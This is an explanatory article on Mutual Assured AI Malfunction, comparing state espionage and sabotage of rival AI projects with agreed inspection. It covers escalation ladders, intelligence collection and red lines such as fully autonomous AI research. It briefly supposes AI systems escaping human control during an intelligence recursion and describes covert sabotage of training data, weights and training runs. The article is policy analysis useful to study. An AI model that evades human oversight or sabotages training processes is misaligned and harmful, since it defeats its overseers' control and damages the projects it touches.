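# Spying and Sabotage in Place of Agreed Inspection of AI Development

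## Agreed inspection and the alternative of spying

Agreed inspection of AI development means checks that the inspected company or state has consented to, usually under a treaty or law. Under some proposals for restraining dangerous AI, states would instead spy on rival AI projects, threaten to sabotage those that go too far, and have their intelligence agencies watch AI companies at home. The best known of these proposals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes as a form of deterrence between great powers.

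### What goes into frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. To make such a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a program containing billions of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts until the program does its tasks well. The trained weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Training takes many thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers.

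Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names computing power, data and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. Researchers develop the algorithms, and Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter for frontier work. Data centers are easier to detect from outside than new training methods because they take up land, draw power and give off heat, while a researcher may need very little hardware to test an idea. Scher cites Peter Barnett, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants frontier development halted. Barnett found that developers had worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. The figure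 alone makes secret research look easier than it is, because many ideas that do well in small trials fail in large ones, and a developer needs far more computing power to learn which ones work at scale.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four risks that lead people to want limits on AI development: loss of human control over AI systems, misuse by terrorists or other reckless actors, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of soon building superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more worried about one route to it, fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Suppose an AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even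 if this speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

A state that alone developed superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Foreign governments could reasonably fear for their country's survival, a possibility that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". It is disputed how far superintelligence would overturn the military balance. The political scientist James Fearon, cited as a doubter in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to beat. This dispute matters less for spying and sabotage than one might expect because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could push states to shoot early in a crisis.

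### Watching with consent and without it

The standard example of agreed inspection is the monitoring of nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it holds and where. The agency keeps accounts of the material and sends inspectors to check it on site. It also uses remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this combination of methods as a frequent reference point for AI proposals. Such arrangements take time. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA's model inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded.

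*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections at three kinds of site. Inspectors would gauge the size of data centers and check their hardware. They would count the chips made at chip factories. At AI developers, they would interview staff, audit records of training runs and possibly read code. All of these inspections need the host's permission.

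National technical means are a state's own methods of remote collection, such as satellites and signal interception, used to check what another state does without needing its agreement. Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. A satellite can photograph cooling equipment, and an infrared sensor can detect the heat of a large computing site even when the building's purpose is hidden. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because arms-control monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for the harm an AI system might do. A photograph can identify a missile, but it can't show whether a data center is training a dangerous model or answering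 homework questions.

A state that has not been invited to inspect needs espionage to tell the difference, which means secretly collecting information from inside the target. Spies might recruit an engineer, intercept staff messages or break into a network. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be easy at most AI companies, and that a single unpatched flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace chat program, would be enough. Arms control treaties have often legally protected monitoring by satellite, but never the recruitment of engineers as spies.

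Covert sabotage goes further than spying, because the attacker damages the project while hiding its own involvement. An insider might tamper with the training data or the weights, or hackers might secretly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

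A state can also threaten sabotage to deter a rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching harmful consequences to it. The deterring state announces a red line that will trigger a response if crossed, and its rival must believe that it has the means and the will to respond. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Punishment threatens harm beyond failure, such as economic sanctions after a successful invasion. In AI, a threat to ruin a rival's training run is denial, while a threat to attack assets unrelated to AI is punishment. Denial is generally less escalatory, but it deters only if the sabotage would stop the project.

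A state can use these tools on foreign governments' projects and foreign companies, but a government that hopes to restrain its rivals also has reason to watch the companies on its own territory. MAIM, as MIRI reads it, includes limits on a state's own AI development as well as the coercion of rivals, and a government can hardly vouch for those limits if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. It could watch them openly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, a precedent that Scher suggests for AI laboratories. But an intelligence agency could also gather much of the same information without telling the company, from intercepted communications, informants, or financial records that show chip rentals and hiring. These techniques overlap heavily with those used on foreign targets, though the agency is restrained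 mainly by the risk of retaliation when it spies abroad, and by the law and the rights of the people it watches when it spies at home.

### Why some expect no agreement

Consent makes checking much easier, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will give it, or that it would be worth much if they did. They argue against a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would pause once tests showed that a model had hazardous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. They object that militaries want exactly those abilities.

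That argument is persuasive about hacking but less so about loss of control, since no military wants a system that nobody can control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) build their case for cooperation on this point in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the main obstacle to agreement is a lack of reliable information about the other side, and inspection could supply it.

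The second objection is that each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would therefore continue its own work. Hendrycks and colleagues write of an "absence of verification mechanisms" that would leave a treaty toothless, but the paper they cite for this, by Wasil and colleagues, catalogs ten such mechanisms and reports that states have long experience with several of them. "Absence" is therefore too strong, though the paper concedes that an adversary could evade any single method, for instance by putting a data center underground, and that methods relying on specially designed chips need more development. A fairer version of the worry is that no one has tried these methods against a determined government hiding an AI project, and that small-scale algorithmic research might escape all of them.

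The remaining objection is that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also show it things it can use against the other. Katzke and Futerman call this the transparency-security tradeoff, a term from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. This tradeoff has obstructed agreements before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because a valuable training method may be simple enough for an inspector to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether the inspected side is complying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes another option,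 which is to limit inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

The risk of leaks from inspection is, however, a weak argument for espionage. Spies take secrets too, and a state that refuses inspectors and is spied on instead loses its chance to limit what outsiders see. The risk explains why governments might refuse inspection, but it doesn't show that they would be safer without it.

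### From a moratorium to mutual sabotage

The idea of using force against AI projects reached a wide public on March 29, 2023, when TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this was too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on computing power over time. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

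Many readers took this as a call for nuclear attack. Yudkowsky denied this in notes added over the next two days, saying that the strike would be conventional, though the allies should accept some risk that a nuclear-armed target would retaliate. He granted that treaties normally bind only their signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for acting against an outsider. He also wrote that the allies should say in advance what would make them strike, because unclear commitments had helped to start both world wars. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

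The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave quite different advice in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November. Its leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts and to give the project a top defense priority rating. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Racing to AGI remains a popular idea in American politics. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they see little sign so far that China is determined to race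 to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman published their reply a month after the commission's report. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a rival government that understands this has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep an enormous project secret, or if its rivals believed they might win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman concluded that states should agree not to race and verify compliance.

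Hendrycks and colleagues, whose draft Katzke contributed to, started from the same prediction and drew a different policy from it. They thought that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to see from orbit and would provoke countermeasures, but that expecting these countermeasures might deter every state from trying. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this is supposed to maintain stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". Barnett and Scher, who prefer an agreed halt, also say that a regime of threatened sabotage could stall AI progress without any international cooperation.

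MAIM and Yudkowsky's moratorium both rely on intelligence to find the offending project, and both contemplate attacks on data centers, but for different purposes. Yudkowsky's airstrike enforces a rule that a coalition of states has agreed on and accepted for itself, even if the country it hits never signed. MAIM can operate with no agreed rule. MAIM's proponents would welcome inspections and hope that states will accept them to lower the risk of sabotage, but deterrence is meant to work before any inspections begin.

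Without an agreement, each state has to do alone the work that a treaty would have divided among its parties. It has to detect a rival's project despite any concealment, and judge from incomplete evidence whether the project is dangerous or merely large. It then has to make a threat that the rival understands and believes, and if the threat fails, carry out sabotage that sets the project back. Afterwards it has to deal with the consequences, which may include retaliation, legal claims and, if it has turned its agencies on its own companies, a loss of liberty at home. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. A state may attack a commercial data center that it mistook for a superintelligence project, or make no threat against a real project because it never noticed it.

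## How threats of sabotage are meant to restrain AI projects

The argument for MAIM starts with what a state could do if it alone controlled superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any single weapon than about a state whose superhuman scientists and engineers could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Some of those weapons might neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave two examples: an effective missile defense, and AI that can find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Rivals could feel threatened even if they didn't believe the leading state planned any of this. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence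 peacefully would not reassure Russia.

*AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, argues that a builder endangers its rivals if it keeps control of its system and all states, including its allies, if it loses control. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whatever it thinks the odds of control are, which helps the argument because nobody knows those odds. But the rival must believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, since a government that regards AI as an ordinary industry has no reason to attack data centers.

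Hendrycks and colleagues infer from this that states will act before a rival finishes. Critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and MIRI's David Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, because that is their job. This is a good reason to expect spying and preparation, but a weaker reason to expect a president to order an attack on another nuclear power, which no agency does routinely. Barnett and Scher list precedents for sabotage: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets was a superpower, and Germany was already at war with the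 saboteurs.

The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to find and disrupt. Data centers give off heat that makes them easier to detect, and lax security at most laboratories makes spying and sabotage easier. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chain for AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could bury its data center, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

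If all this is true and every government knows it, a state considering a bid for superintelligence will expect to lose its investment and will hold back. Hendrycks expects rivalry to continue in robotics, chips and drones, and told Frazier and colleagues that states might build superintelligence much later on terms that others could accept, such as a multilateral project with shared benefits. But the restraint has to be mutual. If only one side can see the other's projects, the threat restrains only the side being watched. Barnett and Scher note that stability would require enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage on each side, which is not guaranteed. Hendrycks calls the United States "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence and thinks that America needs to get better at spying on programs abroad.

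### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists. They write in the abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in the paper's answers to frequently asked questions they write that it "may soon exist" and add that they are not advocating attacks. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by the same three authors, they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks said in the podcast that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China was already talking about such a regime.

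These statements are easier to reconcile if one separates vulnerability from deterrence. AI projects may well be vulnerable to sabotage today, but a developer that doesn't expect sabotage will not hold back because of it. Deterrence therefore begins only when governments recognize the danger, and in 2025 that recognition was still a forecast. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a reader passed on a related point from the journalist Robert Wright: on current projections, a rational adversary of the United States should already have been sabotaging American projects. The reader wondered whether adversaries were holding off because they expected to steal the results.

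The paper's forecast is also distinct from its advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recasts the paper as three claims that lead to two conclusions, one about what states will do and one about what they should do. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One can accept the first and reject the second, for instance by agreeing that states will be tempted to attack but concluding that they should remove the temptation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, was giving advice when it urged policymakers to carry out the strategy.

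By September 2025 the description of MAIM had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja call the default "unstructured preemption", in which states attack whenever they feel threatened, and use the name MAIM only for a more orderly arrangement that states could make out of it. This version is more defensible, but it gives up the advantage of presenting MAIM as simply how things are, which there would be little point in arguing against. If states have to build MAIM, it competes with other arrangements they could build.

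### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses to a threatening AI project by severity, and an attacker is supposed to escalate only as far as necessary. They call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks".

Espionage comes first. It does no damage, and a government can use it to learn whether there is anything to worry about and, if so, what to target. A state would want to spy even if it never intended to go further.

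The next step in escalation is covert sabotage. Developers often can't predict how a large training run will turn out, so the victim may blame its own engineers when one fails. The attacker delays the project with little diplomatic damage. But a victim that doesn't suspect sabotage learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate, and will probably try again.

An overt cyberattack disables a data center, or the power and cooling it depends on, without disguising the sabotage. The victim then knows that somebody objects to its AI project, even if it can't prove who, and its public and allies may know too.

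Above that on the ladder are physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as a last resort and probably unnecessary, and in the podcast Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", since a state could disable a nearby power plant instead. The ladder ranks attacks mainly by how openly warlike they are, which matters for how a government will react, but a higher rung does not always endanger more people. A cyberattack on a power plant that also serves a city could hurt more people than a missile that hits an isolated building at night.

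The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI, or moves up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. Sabotage on the lower rungs works by denial, while wider hostilities threaten punishment, which could in principle deter a project that no saboteur can reach. Barnett and Scher's version of the ladder also includes destroying AI chip supply chains, which would harm far more than one project because the whole world buys chips from a few factories.

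### Keeping the standoff stable

Most of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns how such a standoff could go wrong. A government that discovers an intrusion in a data center might mistake it for the start of a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder, and their readiness to use it, known in advance so that a limited attack is recognized as limited. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, because a government that has only missiles must either fire one or do nothing.

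Hendrycks argues that data centers should be built in remote places, so that an attack on one does not hit a city. This follows the nuclear-era idea of city avoidance, which meant aiming at military bases instead of populations. He applies the same idea to power supplies, because attacking a plant that serves only the data center is much safer for civilians than attacking one that also powers homes and hospitals.

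Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to protect their AI projects too well. They have in mind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. A data center built to survive sabotage would suggest that its owner meant to go ahead regardless, and rivals might attack before it was finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects came to resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

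The strategy depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, but it also calls for developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence so that terrorists can't steal them. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks puts security against terrorists ahead of security against superpowers. He argues in the podcast that stopping a superpower's spies would take many years and would mean removing Chinese staff and requiring security clearances, which would badly hurt competitiveness. That priority may be right for now, but it will be hard to keep terrorists out without also making sabotage harder for states. A developer that fixes its software against criminals also closes some openings that a foreign agency was using, and *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI-driven surveillance will make covert sabotage harder over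 time. States could therefore lose the middle rungs of the escalation ladder, between spying and physical attack, even if no developer sets out to block them.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They want to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. History gives some support to both lessons, since the superpowers limited their missile defenses but also spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos that could survive an attack. A data center's owner sees it as an asset that must survive, like a missile submarine, but a rival who fears superintelligence sees a data center that can't be stopped as more like a missile shield.

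Deterrence depends on leaders who want to survive and can weigh costs. A terrorist group or reckless regime with a large stock of AI chips might ignore every threat, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips and stop smuggling. The superpowers could cooperate on this even while they threaten each other. Hendrycks notes that neither the United States nor China gains if such groups can engineer viruses or attack critical infrastructure.

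Sabotage could also hit the wrong target, because ordinary services such as chatbots run on the same kind of chips as dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses and to let rivals observe the difference. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. (The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.) Separating the two kinds of work would spare the wider economy and make threats more precise. It would also cost developers money, because a company that runs its research and its customer services on separate machines can't move chips between them as demand changes.

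The remaining guesswork is another reason to want AI inspectors, since without them a state would have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such inspection as speculative, but think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand it.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely as an allusion. In both cases each side is vulnerable, knows it, and holds back, but MAD works through retaliation and MAIM through preemption.

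| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the attack | A nuclear attack that has already happened | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat |
| What the attacker aims at | The enemy's society and armed forces | The AI project, and other assets only at the top of the ladder |
| What has to survive | Enough nuclear weapons to strike back | The ability to reach the project before it succeeds |
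| Who has to identify whom | The victim must know who attacked | The saboteur must find the right project |
| Which defenses destabilize | Missile shields | Hardened data centers |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | Some years without a bid for superintelligence, until better verification is in place |

Critics have objected that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that cyberattacks are hard to attribute and retaliation is unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. That is correct when the developer is deterred by the prospect of its project failing. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and for this purpose attribution matters a good deal, because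 a developer hit by an anonymous attack may realize that someone objects without knowing whose objection it would have to satisfy.

Under MAD, a government with secure second-strike forces, the weapons that survive a first attack, can take time to check whether a warning is real, because it could still retaliate later. MAIM relies instead on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. Second-strike forces still matter, however, because states fear a rival's superintelligence partly for its potential to find or intercept them. A state that fears this has to act while its nuclear deterrent still works.

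A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because sabotage benefits the state that carries it out. A leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the enemy, so strategists have long questioned whether leaders would carry out nuclear threats. But sabotage may have to be repeated. MAD can succeed for decades without anyone using a weapon, whereas a rival that restarts its project after each setback must be sabotaged each time. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear efforts, which they call "ongoing".

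### The 2025 restatement

Critics had complained that MAIM lacked a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the red line is intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that developers already do. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were engineering the next generation with full autonomy.

They choose this activity for two reasons. First, recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which is their answer to Wildeford and Delaney's point that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Second, humans would oversee the work least when the systems were changing fastest, so the danger of losing control would be high. They add that most frontier AI companies are planning for recursion, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how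 AI that helps make smarter AI could convert "a temporary lead" into a lasting one.

Abecassis objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could adopt earlier red lines if recursion proved too late. They acknowledge that these finer limits depend on transparency and verification. A company could also exploit the word "fully" by keeping a few employees to approve decisions that AI systems had in effect already made, then denying that its research was fully autonomous. A foreign agency would have trouble proving otherwise.

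Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Similarly, courts enforce laws with vague standards, such as those that require people to be "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI" would be too vague to guide behavior, and they want governments to keep talking so that each learns what the others will tolerate.

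The power grid example is weaker than it looks because if a cyberattack caused a national blackout, both governments would know within minutes that something extreme had happened, whatever the exact limit was. A data center running an intelligence recursion might look from outside like any other busy data center. Governments would then be unsure both where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it, so a cautious developer could provoke an attack while a reckless one escaped notice.

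Jason Ross Arnold objected in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't reliably see rivals' progress and could be caught off guard by a sudden advance. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In their view, a state that bids for total dominance is the aggressor, and a state that threatens to stop it is defending itself. Without MAIM, they expect the same fears to produce earlier and less controlled attacks. A country with a weak AI program might even prefer open preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the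 leaders.

A government that believes its rival is about to gain a weapon it cannot counter will consider force, with or without MAIM. But MAIM would add things that a race does not require, including larger arsenals of cyberattacks aimed at AI projects and a public expectation of sabotage. Once governments expect sabotage, they may mistake an accidental breakdown in a training run for an attack.

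Whether MAIM is worth its drawbacks depends on the alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with an opaque and heavily fortified race, and it looks good against that. It also has to do better than other policies, and the comparison is harder when those policies also aim at stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* proposes one such policy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed proposal of its kind but recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't restrain themselves unless someone can make them, and they present threats as a route to agreed inspection. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because a determined rival would still have to spend money on defenses and might choose less dangerous methods.

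## What spy agencies can learn about a foreign AI project

To usefully threaten a rival's AI project, a state has to know the project's size, the researchers' methods, how well their models work and what the leaders intend. MIRI points out that deterrence by sabotage depends on outsiders noticing a certain level of AI progress early enough to stop what would follow. The safest ways of collecting intelligence mostly reveal a project's size, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

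### Satellite imagery

An AI data center is easy to recognize from above if the analyst already knows where it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual layout, a broad flat-roofed hall surrounded by substations, backup generators and cooling fans. The cooling equipment is the most useful part, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. An analyst can count the cooling units to estimate how much power the site can use and roughly how many chips it could run. Using this method, the research group Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, compared with a published figure of 300. The range is wide partly because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn.

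Pictures taken during construction may show how many rows of server racks a data hall will hold. Once the roof is on, ordinary photographs can't show the chips or what they are doing. Thermal images could show whether a site is running, but not what the chips are computing. The imaging company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can detect heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is probably enough to show warm roofs and chillers.

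Unreported sites are much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even large data centers may look too generic to identify, and that smaller ones can sit inside existing commercial buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of data centers draw more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100 chips. It recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for unreported data centers.

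### Financial and supply records

An agency can start with the few factories that make advanced AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching what those factories buy. If a factory orders more materials than its reported output requires, it may be making chips it doesn't report. Wasil and colleagues recommend using customs data, which can show where key components went. Bank records can show who is renting chips or hiring.

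These records can reveal a project's size before a building is finished, and they sometimes hint at the project's methods, for instance if a laboratory recruits many specialists in one technique. But even accurate records are a weak guide to intent. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling high-end chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

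### Intercepted communications

Intercepted staff messages can show which experiments worked, what managers ordered and what worried the engineers. Messages between a company's executives and government officials are probably the best evidence of intent, since they may show whether the state wants a weapon or a commercial product. But encryption may prevent agencies from reading messages, and people who expect spies will discuss sensitive matters in person. Intercepted messages also need interpretation, because executives exaggerate their progress to investors and ministers, and a leader may not yet have decided what to do with a powerful model.

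### Human sources

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists many of the people a data center depends on, including AI researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians. A technician may know that a hall has been running at full load for a month, and a researcher may know the reason for it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak.

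An AI project can run with a small research staff, which gives a spy agency few people to recruit as informants but makes it easier to know whom to watch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest following the professional activities of scientists who work for AI developers. A well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret program, or may just have taken a job at a company that keeps its work private.

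Human sources may also become less useful as a project gets more dangerous. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automation could leave fewer people in AI research, and that those who remain could lose their detailed understanding of the work. A recruited engineer might then know that AI agents were running thousands of experiments but be unable to explain what the agents had found.

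### Network intrusion

A spy inside a developer's network could copy code, test results and the records of experiments. Scher notes that research is hard enough that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas, which often leaves a paper trail. AI agents leave a longer trail because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they produce extensive logs and written reasoning. Automating research may therefore make network intrusion more informative while making human sources less so.

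An intruder can sometimes work from inside the data center. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes the risk in colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building. Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A neighboring tenant or a maintenance contractor could plant a listening device or replace a component with one that sends data elsewhere. Software flaws sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems. These methods are more likely to work against a project that rents space abroad than against a site like Colossus, which only one company uses.

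Access is also unequal. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that weaknesses in existing data centers could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to their government and China puts fewer limits on domestic counterintelligence. American agencies get some help from the models Chinese companies publish, but a company's best work may be unfinished or withheld.

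Some officials assume the worst about what they cannot see. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Mr. Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on China's AI: "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." This assumption is prudent when planning defenses but dangerous when deciding whom to sabotage, because it treats the absence of evidence as a reason for alarm.

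### From buildings to autonomous research

A spy agency can generally find a large data center more easily than it can learn how many chips are inside or whether they are running. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers, and harder still to learn how capable an unreleased model is. A new algorithm may be a few pages of code that a handful of people understand, so an agency will probably miss it unless it has a source among them or access to their files.

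The start of an intelligence recursion may be the hardest development to detect. AI systems would take over from people in deciding what to try next, but the company could cross that red line while still using the same building, chips and staff.

To follow that change, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of automation and its effects, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what AI agents have permission to do. They think outsiders could feasibly start with public estimates of only two, the number of researchers and the division of computing power between uses. The rest depend mainly on company data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that many of the most informative signs, such as the rate of experiments and the share of code that agents write, are proprietary.

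Even complete access to a foreign AI project wouldn't show whether its research had become too automated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that measures of automation lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would be too high. Half of Google's new code was AI-generated by early 2026, as Chan and colleagues report, but that figure could rise to 100 percent while people still chose every research project. The company's own managers might disagree about whether human approval had become a formality.

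To enforce this red line by espionage, a state would need continuous access to research plans, agents' logs and chip allocations, because a company could hand over control between checks. It would need that access at every developer able to attempt a recursion. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and there are others in Europe and China, besides any secret government projects. The targets would include research managers and the engineers who supervise AI agents, many of whom work for private companies in friendly countries. The state would need about as much access as a resident inspector would have, but its spies couldn't openly ask an engineer to explain a confusing log.

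A large recursion might still leave traces outside the company running it. If the company moved many of its chips from customer service to research, its customers might notice slower service, or its suppliers might see a rush of new orders. An agency could use such clues to decide where to look more closely, but an ordinary training run could produce them too.

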